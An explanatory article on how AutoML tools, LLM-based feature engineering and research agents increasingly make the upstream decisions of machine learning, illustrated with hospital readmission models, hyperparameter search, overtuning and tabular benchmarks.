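# How machine learning tools and AI research agents are taking over problem formulation

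## The decisions made before a model is trained or a study begins

Problem formulation turns a goal or a curiosity into a defined task, with a target or a question, data and a measure of success. Machine learning fits a program, called a model, to past examples so that it can make predictions about new ones. Problem formulation comes before that fitting or, in research, before the first experiment. The choices involved are upstream decisions, which are made before any results exist and limit which results are possible.

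Software now makes a growing share of the decisions that come before a model is trained or a study begins. Automated machine learning (AutoML) searches for a good model once somebody has defined the task. Data-science agents use the language models behind chatbots to write and run the code for a whole analysis from a written request. Research agents use the same kind of model to propose hypotheses, run studies and write them up.

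### A hospital decides whom to telephone

A hospital that discharges more patients than its nurses can telephone might want a model to help decide who gets a call. Du, Anada and colleagues (*Effectiveness of Postdischarge Telephone Calls in Reducing Hospital Utilization*, 2026) ran a trial of post-discharge calls at Fraser Health, a Canadian health authority. Nurses called up to 70 patients a day, about 48 hours after discharge, and asked about medication, symptoms and follow-up appointments.

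The team starts with the **goal**. Most hospitals would choose fewer readmissions, and American ones have a financial reason to. *Implementation and Continuous Monitoring of an Electronic Health Record* explains that the agency that runs Medicare can cut a hospital's inpatient payments by up to 3% for a high 30-day readmission rate. But a hospital that chooses this goal may have picked an outcome that telephone calls barely change. Across 7,091 patients, Du and colleagues found that assigning someone to a call lowered emergency visits by about 28% over a week and 12% over a month, with no statistically significant change in readmissions. *Effects of a Multimodal Transitional Care Intervention in Patients at High Risk* reports a randomised trial that combined teaching before discharge with two calls afterwards, and found no fall in readmissions and a small rise in deaths.

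The next decision is the **target variable**, the recorded quantity that the model learns to predict. In *Thirty-Day Readmission Risk Stratification at Hospital Discharge*, Po, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a readmission model at a branch of National Taiwan University Hospital. Their target was readmission to the same hospital, for any reason, within 30 days. The records did not include returns to other hospitals or reliably distinguish scheduled returns from emergencies. Small errors in a target also matter. While revising the paper, the team discovered that the readmission rate they had first reported, 9.7%, covered only days 15 to 30. The rate for the full 30 days was 20.8%, and they had to rerun all the later analyses.

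**Data and features** come next. Features are the model's inputs, and Po and colleagues had five: age band, sex, length of stay, broad diagnosis group and where the patient went after discharge. They presumably also wanted data on earlier readmissions, but that field was blank in 99.9% of records. Hospitals often keep facts such as whether anyone at home can help the patient in nursing notes, which are harder for a model to use than administrative fields.

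The **metric** is the number the team uses to compare candidate models. A common one, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who came back had a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who did not. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 0.5, and the hospital's existing rule for flagging high-risk patients had an AUROC of 0.527. Po and colleagues chose between models using a different metric, AUPRC, which is higher when a model ranks the patients who come back near the top of the list.

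Researchers also choose the **algorithm**, the procedure that fits the model, and its **hyperparameters**, the settings fixed before training, such as the maximum depth of a decision tree. The Taiwanese team tried logistic regression (a weighted sum of the inputs, converted into a probability), a random forest (many decision trees whose answers are averaged) and Extreme Gradient Boosting (trees added one at a time, each correcting the errors of those before it).

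A model can do well on patients it has already seen by memorising them, so teams divide their records into three sets. They fit models on the training data, compare them on the validation data, and leave the test data alone until they have chosen one. If a team keeps checking the test data while choosing, it will pick whichever model happens to suit that data, and the final score will overstate the model's performance. Po and colleagues fitted and compared models on discharges from 2017. They split that year's discharges into five parts, trained on four, scored the fifth, and repeated this until each part had been scored, a procedure called cross-validation. They then used discharges from 2018 as the test data, though they call this step "temporal validation".

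The last choice is the **decision threshold**, the score above which a patient gets a call. Po and colleagues drew provisional cutoffs at the 50th, 80th and 95th percentiles of predicted risk. On their 2018 figures, calling everyone above the 80th-percentile cutoff would mean about 13 calls a day and cover 58% of the readmissions. Lowering the cutoff to the 50th percentile would mean 30 calls a day and cover 85%. The right cutoff depends on how many nurses there are, so modelling can't determine it. Thresholds used in practice can be rough. Fraser Health used a standard risk index called LACE and selected patients with a score of 10 or more, or below 9 with a minimum age of 45. As written, the rule omits patients who score exactly 9.

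In practice, the order of these decisions is less tidy. *Measurement as Bricolage* (Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 15 data scientists in healthcare and education, who moved back and forth between decisions and swapped one target for another when the first proved too hard to predict or too expensive to obtain. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (Passi and Barocas, 2019), based on six months with a corporate data-science team, describes how people negotiate the formulation, seldom with explicit ethical considerations in mind.

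### Two reasonable teams, two call lists

Suppose the hospital gives the same records to two teams. One reports to the finance office and counts every readmission within 30 days, because each one fills a bed. The other is made up of discharge nurses who want to find people struggling at home, so they leave out patients on a planned course of treatment. A woman due back in two weeks for chemotherapy is near the top of the finance team's list but isn't on the nurses' list, where a man with heart failure who lives alone has her place.

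The Taiwanese data give some idea of how much this decision matters. One label, for stays the hospital had recorded as planned, accounted for 62.5% of the random forest's feature importance (a rough measure of how much the model relies on an input), and 74% of the patients with that label in 2018 were back within 30 days. When Po and colleagues removed those stays and refitted the model, AUROC fell from 0.816 to 0.726, because much of the model's apparent skill at identifying patients at risk had come from identifying patients with scheduled admissions.

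Watson-Daniels, Barocas and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Target Multiplicity*, measured how the choice of target affects which patients a model selects, using a partly synthetic copy of records from a large American hospital. They trained models on three defensible targets: total healthcare costs, avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and the number of active chronic illnesses. Each model selected the 3% of patients it ranked at highest risk. For three of the outcomes the study compared, the share of the outcome that each group accounted for differed by less than five percentage points between groups, while the share of Black patients differed by more than ten.

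The researchers also measured how many selections could change. When they fixed the target and varied only the choice among nearly equally good models, at most slightly more than 2% of selections could change. Letting the weights on the three targets vary raised this to nearly 5%. When they selected the top 10% of patients instead, more than half of those chosen stayed on the list whatever the weights. Either team would call the sickest patients. The choice of definition affects patients further down the list, who have no way of knowing that their place depended on it.

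### The same choices in research

A study begins with similar choices under other names. Someone chooses the research area, the research question, the method, and which results to report. In the Fraser Health trial, the area was care after discharge, and the question was whether one telephone call reduces emergency visits. Each day, a research assistant used a spreadsheet's random-number function to choose which patients to call, and the rest received usual care.

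Reporting looks like the least of these choices, and here it decided how the trial reads. With emergency visits as the main outcome, the calls worked. With readmissions as the main outcome, the same data would have made a null result. The researchers registered the trial in September 2025, three years after it ended, so no public record fixes the order of the outcomes in advance. The abstract also lists seven-day emergency visits as a primary outcome where the methods section has them as secondary. (The team did base its sample size on 30-day emergency visits, which suggests that this one, at least, was the main outcome from the start.)

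Software can take part in any of these decisions. Fujimura (2026) writes in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* that with earlier research agents, people chose where to look and which outputs to show, and the system generated ideas in between. Fujimura therefore treats the choice of area, the choice of question and the choice of what to report as separate decisions, and tests what happens when a person chooses only a broad area.

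### Four roles in one decision

Asking whether a person or a machine made a decision is usually too coarse, because each decision involves four roles: proposing the options, setting the criterion for comparing them, selecting one by that criterion, and either accepting the result or sending it back.

In the Taiwan study, the researchers proposed three candidate algorithms and set the criterion for choosing among them, the highest AUPRC on the 2017 data. A computer could then make the selection as well as anyone, by comparing three numbers. People still decided whether to accept the model, and they held back. Its predictions triggered no care, and the paper recommends a silent run first, with the predictions hidden from staff. The choice of criterion mattered more than the selection. On the 2018 data, the random forest led Extreme Gradient Boosting on AUPRC, 0.593 to 0.589, but trailed it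 on AUROC, 0.816 to 0.817. Those gaps are trivial, but they show that whoever chooses the metric can end up determining which algorithm wins.

With a threshold, people choose the cutoff and software applies it to each case. *A Causal Machine Learning Framework for Predicting Preventable Hospital Readmissions* (2020) describes Kaiser Permanente hospitals where people set the criterion once, at a risk score of 25 or more. Software then assigns every patient who meets it to a follow-up programme, without anyone selecting patients individually.

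A person can keep one role and lose the others because each role works only with what the others pass along. A manager whose only role is to accept the finished model sees an AUROC of 0.816, and won't learn about the planned returns unless someone ran the analysis without them. If the manager only sets the criterion and asks for the highest score, the result may be a model that relies on appointments. Someone who selects from a list drawn up by others has real power over the outcome, but can't choose an option that was left off the list.

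*Atria Dawn* (2026), which examined AI-assisted project work, found that people made the final choice in 85.5% of decisions about methods and parameters, and AI in 9.2%. The 85.5% alone overstates people's control, because the most common arrangement, at 55.4% of these decisions, was for AI to propose options and a person to select from them. Even among the 151 tasks that participants judged infeasible without AI, a person selected the final goal in 144.

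### Seven levels of automation

An older way to describe the division of labour is to count the steps that software performs. *AutoML to Date and Beyond* (Karmaker, Hassan and colleagues, 2020) sorts machine-learning tools into seven levels this way. One of the steps is prediction engineering, which means attaching the right outcome to each past case and building training and test sets from the result.

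| Level | What software does | Examples in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing; people code everything by hand | Python, Java, C++ |
| 1 | Trains a model with a ready-made algorithm | Basic decision-tree implementations |
| 2 | Also helps to explore and test alternative models, as a separate step | Scikit-learn, TensorFlow, WEKA |
| 3 | Trains models and searches among alternatives jointly | Auto-WEKA, DataRobot, H2O |
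| 4 | Also builds the features | ML Bazaar, RapidMiner |
| 5 | Also does the prediction engineering | ComposeML with a Level 4 system |
| 6 | Also formulates the task, summarises results and recommends | None |

Most tools at the time were at Levels 1 to 4. In the hospital example, a Level 3 tool needs a finished table that already contains the target and the features, while a Level 4 tool can build the features itself. A Level 5 tool would also work out from the raw records which past patients count as readmitted. At Level 6, a doctor would state an aim and the system would suggest what to predict. Karmaker and colleagues put three question marks in the row for Level 6 because such a system would need, among other things, a way to search an enormous space of possible prediction tasks.

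The scale records whether software performs a step, but not who set the criterion for it. It also has no separate step for choosing the metric or the threshold, although both can change the call list. Newer scales divide the levels differently, but their highest levels are similar. *Data Agents* (2026) borrows its six levels from the standard for self-driving cars and ends with systems that need no human involvement. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) describes a range from making operational decisions within human goals to choosing research directions. In *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on building a language model for mathematics and search, the highest level begins where AI identifies its own research objectives. The report rates parts of the development work separately, which shows differences that a single grade for the whole project would have hidden. None of the work reached the highest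 level, but running experiments reached the one below it, and designing the model's architecture was rated lower still.

### From choosing algorithms to choosing questions, 2012 to 2026

In August 2012 *Auto-WEKA* (Thornton, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) combined the choice of algorithm and hyperparameters into one automated search; the conference version followed in 2013. By 2020 tools were also building features, but no tool yet filled the top row of the seven-level table. In 2025 a paper generated by The AI Scientist-v2, a research agent, scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop of ICLR, a machine-learning conference. It was one of three submissions, which people had chosen from the agent's outputs. On 29 October 2026 Fujimura reported five runs in which an agent wrote its own candidate questions and chose among them. The only human input on the subject matter was a sentence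 or two naming the area, in an instruction document of about 7,300 words.

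## Choosing the algorithm and its hyperparameters

Po and colleagues compared three algorithms for their readmission model, which a person can do by hand. But each algorithm has its own hyperparameters, and the comparison is fair only if all three are well tuned. Developers automated the choice of algorithm and hyperparameters first because it is the easiest decision to turn into a search. Once a team has fixed the target, the data and the metric, software can score each candidate and look for the best one.

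Thornton and colleagues called this the combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimisation problem, or CASH, and wrote it as a formula:

$$A^*_{\lambda^*} \in \underset{A^{(j)} \in \mathcal{A},\; \lambda \in \Lambda^{(j)}}{\operatorname{argmin}} \; \frac{1}{k} \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathcal{L}\left(A^{(j)}_{\lambda},\, \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{train}},\, \mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}\right)$$

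- $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of available algorithms, and $A^{(j)}$ is one of them, such as a random forest.
- $\Lambda^{(j)}$ is the search space for that algorithm, meaning all the hyperparameter settings the search may consider, and $\lambda$ is one complete choice of settings.
- $k$ is the number of rounds of cross-validation, and $i$ is the number of the current round.
- $\mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{train}}$ is the data used for fitting in round $i$, and $\mathcal{D}^{(i)}_{\text{valid}}$ is the part held back for scoring.
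- $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, a number that is lower when the predictions are better. Thornton and colleagues used the share of cases that a model misclassified.
- "argmin" means the choice that gives the smallest value, and $A^*_{\lambda^*}$ is that choice: the winning algorithm with its winning settings.

In words: keep the candidate with the lowest average loss over the $k$ rounds.

Thornton and colleagues combined choosing an algorithm and setting its hyperparameters into a single search by treating the algorithm as another hyperparameter. Its value determines which other hyperparameters apply. Tree depth, for example, only matters if the chosen algorithm uses trees.

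### Deciding what to try next

The simplest method is grid search, which tries every combination of the values listed for each hyperparameter. Suppose a team lists five values for each of three hyperparameters of Extreme Gradient Boosting. That makes 125 combinations, and with five-fold cross-validation the computer has to fit 625 models. A fourth hyperparameter with five values would raise the number of models to 3,125.

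Random search draws each setting at random from a range, so the team can stop after any number of trials. It also tests more values of each hyperparameter than a grid of the same size. A grid of 125 trials tests only five learning rates, while 125 random trials can test 125, which helps if the learning rate is the setting that matters. But neither method uses the results of earlier trials to choose later ones.

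Bayesian optimisation uses the earlier results. After a few initial trials, it repeats four steps until time runs out:

1. **Fit a surrogate model.** This is a second, cheaper model that predicts the loss of settings the search hasn't tried. For each one it gives a predicted loss, $\mu$, and a measure of uncertainty, $\sigma$.
2. **Pick the next trial.** The software picks the settings with the highest expected improvement over the best loss so far.
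3. **Evaluate it.** The software trains the real model with those settings and measures its loss by cross-validation.
4. **Update.** It adds the result to the record and refits the surrogate.

Step 2 needs a definition. If the best loss so far is $c_{\min}$ and a new trial has loss $c$, the improvement is $c_{\min} - c$, or zero if the new trial is worse. Nobody knows $c$ in advance, so the software averages over the surrogate's prediction. If that prediction is a normal distribution (a bell curve), the average works out as:

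$$\text{EI} = \sigma\left[u\,\Phi(u) + \varphi(u)\right], \qquad u = \frac{c_{\min} - \mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $\varphi(u)$ is the height of the standard bell curve at $u$, and $\Phi(u)$ is the area under it to the left of $u$.

Take the hospital again, with invented numbers. The loss is 1 minus AUPRC, and the best trial so far is a random forest with a loss of 0.410. The surrogate gives these predictions for three possible next trials:

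| Candidate | Predicted loss $\mu$ | Uncertainty $\sigma$ | $u$ | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest with slightly deeper trees | 0.408 | 0.004 | 0.5 | 0.0028 |
| Extreme Gradient Boosting with an untried learning rate | 0.420 | 0.020 | −0.5 | 0.0040 |
| Logistic regression with a new setting | 0.450 | 0.010 | −4 | Almost 0 |

The software tries boosting next, even though boosting's predicted loss is worse than the current best, because the prediction is uncertain enough that the gain might be large. The deeper forest would probably bring only a tiny gain. If boosting's loss turns out to be 0.404, that becomes the new best, and the forest's expected improvement drops from 0.0028 to 0.0003, assuming the prediction for the forest stays the same. If boosting's loss is 0.430 instead, the best loss remains 0.410, and the search would probably go back to the forest.

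The surrogate can be wrong, especially early on. SMAC, the more successful of the two search methods that Thornton and colleagues tested, guards against this by picking every second trial at random. Its surrogate is a random forest, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the average and spread of the individual trees' predictions.

SMAC also saves time by stopping poor trials early. It scores a new candidate on one part of the cross-validation at a time and compares it with the current best on the same parts. If the candidate falls behind, SMAC drops it, sometimes after a single part. Dropping a candidate after one part of the hospital's five-part cross-validation would save four of the five fits. However, a good candidate that scores badly on one part by chance may be dropped and not tried again.

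### Auto-WEKA and auto-sklearn

Thornton and colleagues built Auto-WEKA on top of WEKA, a free collection of machine-learning tools. Auto-WEKA searched over 39 classification algorithms and several methods for discarding uninformative features, with 786 hyperparameters in total. Even if each numerical hyperparameter were limited to ten values, there would be more than $10^{47}$ combinations.

Their tests on 21 datasets showed why the choice of algorithm needs care. With default settings, the best algorithm on one dataset misclassified 4.93% of the test cases and the worst misclassified 99.24%. No algorithm was a safe choice for every dataset, since each had an error rate at least 22% above the best on at least one of them.

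For comparison, the researchers ran a random search that used an average of 400 hours of processor time per dataset. Auto-WEKA used 120 hours and reached a lower cross-validation error on 20 of the 21 datasets. Its advantage was smaller on test data, where it beat both the random search and the default algorithm that did best in cross-validation on 15 datasets, tied on three and lost on three. It did best on each of the 11 largest datasets.

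Auto-sklearn followed in 2015, using a different library, scikit-learn. *An Extensive Experimental Evaluation of Automated Machine Learning Methods* (2020) describes two additions to Auto-WEKA's approach. The first was meta-learning, which uses experience from earlier datasets to choose where to start the search. According to *Towards AutoML in the presence of Drift* (2019), the developers computed 38 summary measures for each of 140 datasets. For a new dataset, auto-sklearn computed the same measures, found the most similar old datasets, and began with settings that had worked on those.

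The second addition was ensembling. A search trains many models and normally discards all but one. Auto-sklearn kept them and combined the predictions of several, which takes little extra computation because the models are already trained. Feurer et al. (2015) reported in *Efficient and Robust Automated Machine Learning* that the system substantially outperformed earlier ones on over 100 datasets and won the first phase of the public ChaLearn AutoML challenge.

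Computing the summary measures took so long that the team ran over time and failed one track of the contest. *Auto-Sklearn 2.0* (Feurer, Eggensperger and colleagues, 2020) replaced them with a fixed portfolio of settings to try first on any dataset. The team built the portfolio by repeatedly adding whichever candidate most reduced the average error across a collection of old datasets, given what the portfolio already contained. This greedy method is guaranteed to close at least 63% of the gap between the worst possible score and the score of the best portfolio of the same size. On 39 test datasets, the new version did better in ten minutes than the original did in an hour.

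Neither tool could invent an algorithm. They could only combine what WEKA or scikit-learn already contained.

### How a search overfits its validation data

One of the three datasets on which Auto-WEKA did worse than the best default algorithm is a table of German credit applicants, with 700 rows for training. The default algorithm had a cross-validation error of 22.45% and a test error of 27.33%. Auto-WEKA with SMAC had a lower cross-validation error (19.59%) but a higher test error (28.33%).

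A search that compares thousands of settings on the same validation data favours the ones that happen to suit that data, just as a team does if it keeps checking the test data. Cross-validation reduces the problem by averaging over several parts of the data, but the search still reuses the same parts for every setting.

In theory the effect could be large. If 100 settings were equally good and each score had an independent random error of one percentage point, the best would look about 2.5 points better than it was. But the errors aren't independent, because every candidate is scored on the same rows. Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Winning by Peeking*, measured the effect in Orcetra, an AutoML tool they had written. Orcetra compared its candidates on the test data and reported the best score. The bias grew with the number of candidates but reached only 0.27 percentage points of accuracy, about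 a fifth of what the standard formula predicted.

A biased score matters less than a bad choice. Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, measured how often a search passes over better settings that it had already found. At each point in a search, the incumbent $\lambda^*_t$ is the setting with the best validation score so far. Overtuning is the difference between the true error of the current incumbent and the lowest true error of any incumbent up to that point:

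$$\text{ot}_t = \text{test}(\lambda^*_t) - \min_{t' \le t}\, \text{test}(\lambda^*_{t'})$$

The researchers then divided this by the largest improvement that any incumbent had made over the starting point. Suppose a search starts with an error of 20%, reaches 15% and ends at 16%. It has lost one of the five points it gained, so its relative overtuning is 0.2. If it ends at 21%, the figure is 1.2, and the team would have done better not to search.

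Schneider and colleagues applied this measure to seven published collections of tuning results. About 60% of the searches had no overtuning, and 70% lost less than a tenth of the possible improvement. But about 10% scored above 1, meaning they ended with a setting worse than the default or the first setting tried. These shares exclude the roughly 38.5% of searches where tuning never improved the test score by more than 0.001. One collection had almost no overtuning, while in two others more than half of the searches had some.

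More data reduced overtuning, as did repeating the cross-validation with different divisions of the data. Flexible algorithms made it worse, particularly CatBoost, a popular version of boosted trees. Longer searches also raised the risk, though less and less as they went on. Bayesian optimisation overtuned slightly more often than random search but lost less performance when it did. Stopping the search early helped only a little, possibly because it can also miss settings that really are better.

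For a hospital with a few hundred records, it makes sense to use computing time to score each candidate more carefully before trying more candidates. Repeating five-fold cross-validation five times takes 25 fits per candidate.

### Tabular AutoML in 2025 and 2026

Current tools for tabular data (rows and columns, like the hospital's records) rely less on finding the single best algorithm. AutoGluon, a widely used open-source tool, fits a fixed list of strong models and combines them.

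*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) showed that combining models can change which algorithm performs best. It selected 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and compared 16 kinds of model on them, testing most kinds with their default settings and 200 random alternatives. CatBoost came first when each algorithm used only its single best setting. When several settings of the same algorithm were combined, three others overtook CatBoost, and neural networks became the strongest single type on average. A simulated ensemble of all the models beat every individual model and AutoGluon.

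The same study found that pretrained tabular models led on small datasets, even without tuning. The developer of such a model trains a large neural network in advance on artificial tables. The user then gives it the records of the hospital's past patients, including their outcomes, along with the records of new patients, and it predicts the new patients' outcomes. Unlike with the methods above, the user doesn't have to fit a new model to the hospital's data or search for settings.

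The best-known family is TabPFN, from the company Prior Labs. In November 2025, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025) reported matching an AutoGluon ensemble tuned for four hours. By May 2026, *TabPFN-3* (2026) had a version more than 100 points ahead of a newer AutoGluon on Elo, a rating based on pairwise comparisons. In September, *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reported that Prior Labs' latest model led AutoGluon 1.6 by 130 points and took a fifth of the time. That lead implies winning about 68% of comparisons, so AutoGluon would still be the better choice on many datasets.

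All three results come from the developer. The public benchmarks aren't fully independent either, since TabArena's maintainers include developers of AutoGluon and TabPFN. Still, *Beyond IID* (2026), which has several authors from Prior Labs, found clear weaknesses in pretrained models, the type the company develops. The study covered 142 datasets, including ones where the test cases come from a later period than the training data or from a group, such as a hospital, that is absent from it. Pretrained models won or tied for first on 70% of the datasets but trailed tuned conventional models on grouped data and on tables with more than 100,000 rows.

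TabPFN-3.5 narrowed that gap and came first overall on the same benchmark, although tuned neural networks still did better on the grouped, later-period and very large datasets. Prior Labs gave its models the group labels on some grouped datasets, which differs slightly from the benchmark's usual procedure.

Pretrained models can still perform worse when the population changes. *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) tested nine of them on three datasets where the test cases differed from the training cases, and all nine performed worse. Prior Labs' lead may not last long. In *TabFM-Auto* (2026), prediction pipelines written by language-model agents took the top five places, ahead of AutoGluon and every pretrained model in the comparison.

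### What the user still supplies

Software clearly fills one of the four roles, selecting the algorithm and its settings, and in many tools it fills a second by proposing them. The user still has to supply most of what defines a good answer.

Someone has to define the **task** by choosing which column to predict and providing a table of features, although some tools now help build the features. Tools may also infer the kind of task, and they can get it wrong. Orcetra treats any target with 20 or fewer distinct values as a set of categories. If the hospital wanted to predict the number of readmissions per patient per year, with values from 0 to 8, Orcetra would treat these as nine unrelated labels. It would then score candidate models by accuracy, so predicting seven readmissions for a patient who had eight would count against a model as much as predicting none.

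Developers usually define the **search space** by writing out a range for each hyperparameter. Erickson and colleagues settled many of their ranges in discussion with the algorithms' designers. A user who accepts these ranges without reading them is still bound by them. With a pretrained model, most of these settings disappear, and the artificial tables used for training take their place. Prior Labs adjusted those tables so that its latest model would handle wide and grouped data better. The company makes these decisions before the hospital opens its data.

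The user can also choose the **metric**, and the tool will use a default otherwise.

The **validation split** depends on how the hospital plans to use the model. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people with the same table of transactions. One wants to find fraud among past transactions and can test on randomly chosen rows. The other wants to stop fraud as it happens and has to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones, because a random split would make the model look better than it will be in use. Similarly, a hospital that wants to score next year's patients should test on a later year, while a company that wants to sell the model to other hospitals should hold back whole hospitals. On two grouped datasets, the study found that using the wrong kind of split substantially changed the ranking of the models. Auto-sklearn 2.0 can choose between cross-validation and a single held-out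 set, but the table doesn't show where the hospital will use the model.

Finally, the user sets the **budget**, usually a limit on computing time, which can decide which tool wins a comparison. Orcetra originally beat AutoGluon and another tool, FLAML, on 57.1% of 513 datasets, with each tool limited to 60 seconds. Zhang and Zhao later found that their tool, Orcetra, checked the clock only between trials and had taken a median of 120 seconds. They reran a subset of the datasets with a strict time limit, equal computing power and no access to the test data during the search. Orcetra's share of wins on that subset fell from 59.4% to 34.3%, about the third expected if the three tools were equally good. Access to the test data accounted for only 4.8 points of the drop, and the extra computing time accounted for most of the rest.

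## Building the input features

Most of the tools in the last section need a finished table, with one row per patient and one column per feature. Hospitals typically store their records in separate tables for patients, admissions and tests, linked by identification numbers. Each patient can have many admissions, and each admission can have many tests. Somebody has to summarise all these records in a single row for each patient, and every way of doing so involves a judgement about what matters.

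A hospital patient might have 20 results for creatinine, a substance in the blood that rises when the kidneys are failing. A team could summarise them by the latest result, the highest, the average or the change since admission. A doctor who believes that unstable kidney function leads to readmission will want the change. A data scientist who takes the average has assumed, perhaps without noticing, that the order of the results doesn't matter, and no algorithm can recover the order from the average.

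De Bie, De Raedt and colleagues argued in *Automating Data Science* (2022) that human expertise in defining the inputs can be critical even when the prediction task is fairly well defined. Researchers have still tried to automate this work. Vazquez examined 19 reviews of AutoML in *A General Recipe for Automated Machine Learning in Practice* (2023) and found that 14 covered feature engineering (building and selecting features), while only two covered task formulation.

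### Summaries stacked across linked tables

In 2015 the MIT researchers Kanter and Veeramachaneni published Deep Feature Synthesis, a method that builds features by following the links between tables. It has three kinds of operation. It can transform a value within a row, such as turning an admission date into a day of the week. It can copy a value from one row to the many rows linked to it, such as a patient's age to each of their admissions. It can also aggregate, or summarise many linked rows in one number, such as a count or an average.

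The result of each operation is a new column, so the software can apply another operation to it. The depth of a feature is the number of operations stacked in this way, and the user sets the maximum. The highest creatinine result during an admission has a depth of one. The average of those highest results across all of a patient's admissions has a depth of two:

$$f(p) = \frac{1}{|A_p|} \sum_{a \in A_p} \; \max_{t \in T_a} \, c_t$$

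- $p$ is the patient, $A_p$ is the set of that patient's admissions, and $|A_p|$ is the number of them.
- $T_a$ is the set of tests during admission $a$.
- $c_t$ is the creatinine result of test $t$.

If a patient's highest results in three admissions were 110, 150 and 220, the feature is their average, 160. A second patient with the same results in the opposite order would also get 160, even though the first patient's kidneys are getting worse and the second's are recovering.

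Even a small database yields many features. Suppose the admissions table has two numerical columns (length of stay and number of medicines) and the tests table has two (creatinine and haemoglobin). The software can take the mean, sum, minimum, maximum or standard deviation of a column, and count rows.

- **Depth one:** five summaries of each of the two admission columns, plus the number of admissions, make 11 features.
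- **Depth two:** the software first builds 11 features for each admission from its tests, in the same way. It then summarises each of these across the patient's admissions in five ways, which makes 55.

That is 66 features from four columns, and adding potassium to the tests table would produce another 25. Many are useless. For instance, the sum of the lowest haemoglobin results from each admission mostly reflects how many times the patient has been admitted. The software therefore has to select features after generating them, which brings back the risk of overfitting the validation data.

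Kanter and Veeramachaneni tested the method in three data-science competitions with nearly 1,000 human entrants. It beat most of the entrants in two competitions. In the third, it reached 94% of the best competitor's score but didn't beat the majority. This was impressive for 2015, but the organisers of such competitions choose the target and the metric in advance, so the software competed only on the later decisions.

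### Features proposed by a language model

Deep Feature Synthesis doesn't use the meaning of a column. If a table stores ward numbers as ordinary numbers, the software will average them just as it averages creatinine levels. A language model can use the column names and whatever it learned in training about kidneys and hospital wards.

Hollmann, Müller and Hutter (2023), in *Large Language Models for Automated Data Science*, introduced the best-known method of this kind, CAAFE (Context-Aware Automated Feature Engineering). It works in four steps:

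1. **Describe the data.** The user writes a description of the dataset. The software adds the column names, the type of data in each column, the share of missing values and ten sample rows.
2. **Propose a feature.** The language model writes a few lines of code that create a new column, with a comment explaining why it should help. It can also propose dropping a column.
3. **Test it.** The software trains a model with and without the change on ten random divisions of the data, and measures the average change in accuracy and in AUROC.
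4. **Keep or reject it.** If the average of those two changes is above zero, the feature stays. The language model then gets the result and proposes another, for ten rounds in all.

For a dataset about strep throat, CAAFE proposed a feature marking patients with both a fever and a runny nose, and added a comment that these are common symptoms of infections such as strep. But doctors usually take a runny nose as a sign of a virus instead. The feature could still improve predictions, because the classifier learns from the data whether it makes strep more or less likely, but a user who trusted the comment would wrongly believe that a runny nose suggests strep.

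Hollmann and colleagues tested CAAFE on 14 small datasets, using GPT-4 as the language model, and compared it with older tools. One was OpenFE, which generates every feature it can from a list of operations and discards the weak ones. These are the average AUROC scores:

| Model making the predictions | No new features | Deep Feature Synthesis | OpenFE | CAAFE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.757 | 0.769 |
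| Random forest | 0.782 | 0.783 | 0.785 | 0.803 |
| AutoGluon | 0.796 | 0.799 | 0.798 | 0.812 |
| TabPFN | 0.798 | 0.791 | 0.798 | 0.822 |

CAAFE came first in every row, but the averages overstate its typical gain. With TabPFN, about three quarters of the total gain came from a single dataset, where the task is to predict whether a finished game of tic-tac-toe is a win for X. AUROC rose from 0.699 to 0.954 on that dataset because GPT-4 could write code that checks for three in a row. The researchers had also cut its training data, since TabPFN solved the task perfectly with the full set. Across the 14 datasets, the median gain was only about 0.002. No rule as simple as three in a row determines hospital readmission, so the median is probably a better guide to what a hospital could expect.

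The comparison also put Deep Feature Synthesis at a disadvantage. The researchers let it only add and multiply columns within a single table, so they didn't test it on linked tables, which it was designed to handle.

### Later methods and comparisons with older tools

Developers have since changed almost every part of CAAFE. OCTree gives the language model the rules of a small decision tree as feedback to show which columns and cutoffs matter. FeatLLM has the model write several sets of yes-or-no rules and combines their predictions. *LLM-FE* (2025) keeps several populations of candidate features and has the model rewrite the better features over many generations.

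In *LATTEArena*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) split 15 such methods into components and tested combinations of them under the same conditions. They chose datasets that are difficult for standard models and included two tools that don't use a language model, AutoFeat and GRFG. GRFG learns by trial and error which operations to apply. They measured each method's gain on validation and test data with a random forest, then gave the same features to AutoGluon. The table shows average gains on classification tasks, in percentage points of accuracy.

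| Method | Validation data | Test data | Test data with AutoGluon |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoFeat | 0.31 | 0.72 | 0.31 |
| GRFG | 3.02 | 0.56 | −0.07 |
| Language model, the combination closest to CAAFE | 2.04 | 0.45 | −0.34 |
| Language model, the combination with the largest validation gain | 3.55 | 0.73 | −0.32 |
| Language model, the combination with the largest test gain | 3.23 | 0.86 | 0.12 |

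Most of the validation gain disappeared on the test data. With AutoGluon, 14 of the 22 language-model combinations in the main results made predictions worse on average, and none matched AutoFeat. The software had selected features that suited one small validation set and one kind of model. AutoGluon can probably find most of the useful patterns without the added features.

The best combination on test data started from 450 examples that GRFG had collected, so it wasn't purely the work of a language model either. Simple step-by-step prompting produced larger validation gains than one of the strongest elaborate methods when Hao and colleagues let both process the same amount of text.

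Language models had some advantages. Most of the combinations took about a tenth of the time that AutoFeat or GRFG needed. On regression tasks, where the target is a quantity, AutoFeat failed to improve even its validation score, and the combination closest to CAAFE gave AutoGluon its largest gain, though the gain was tiny. Hao and colleagues ran most of the tests with GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so a newer model might do better.

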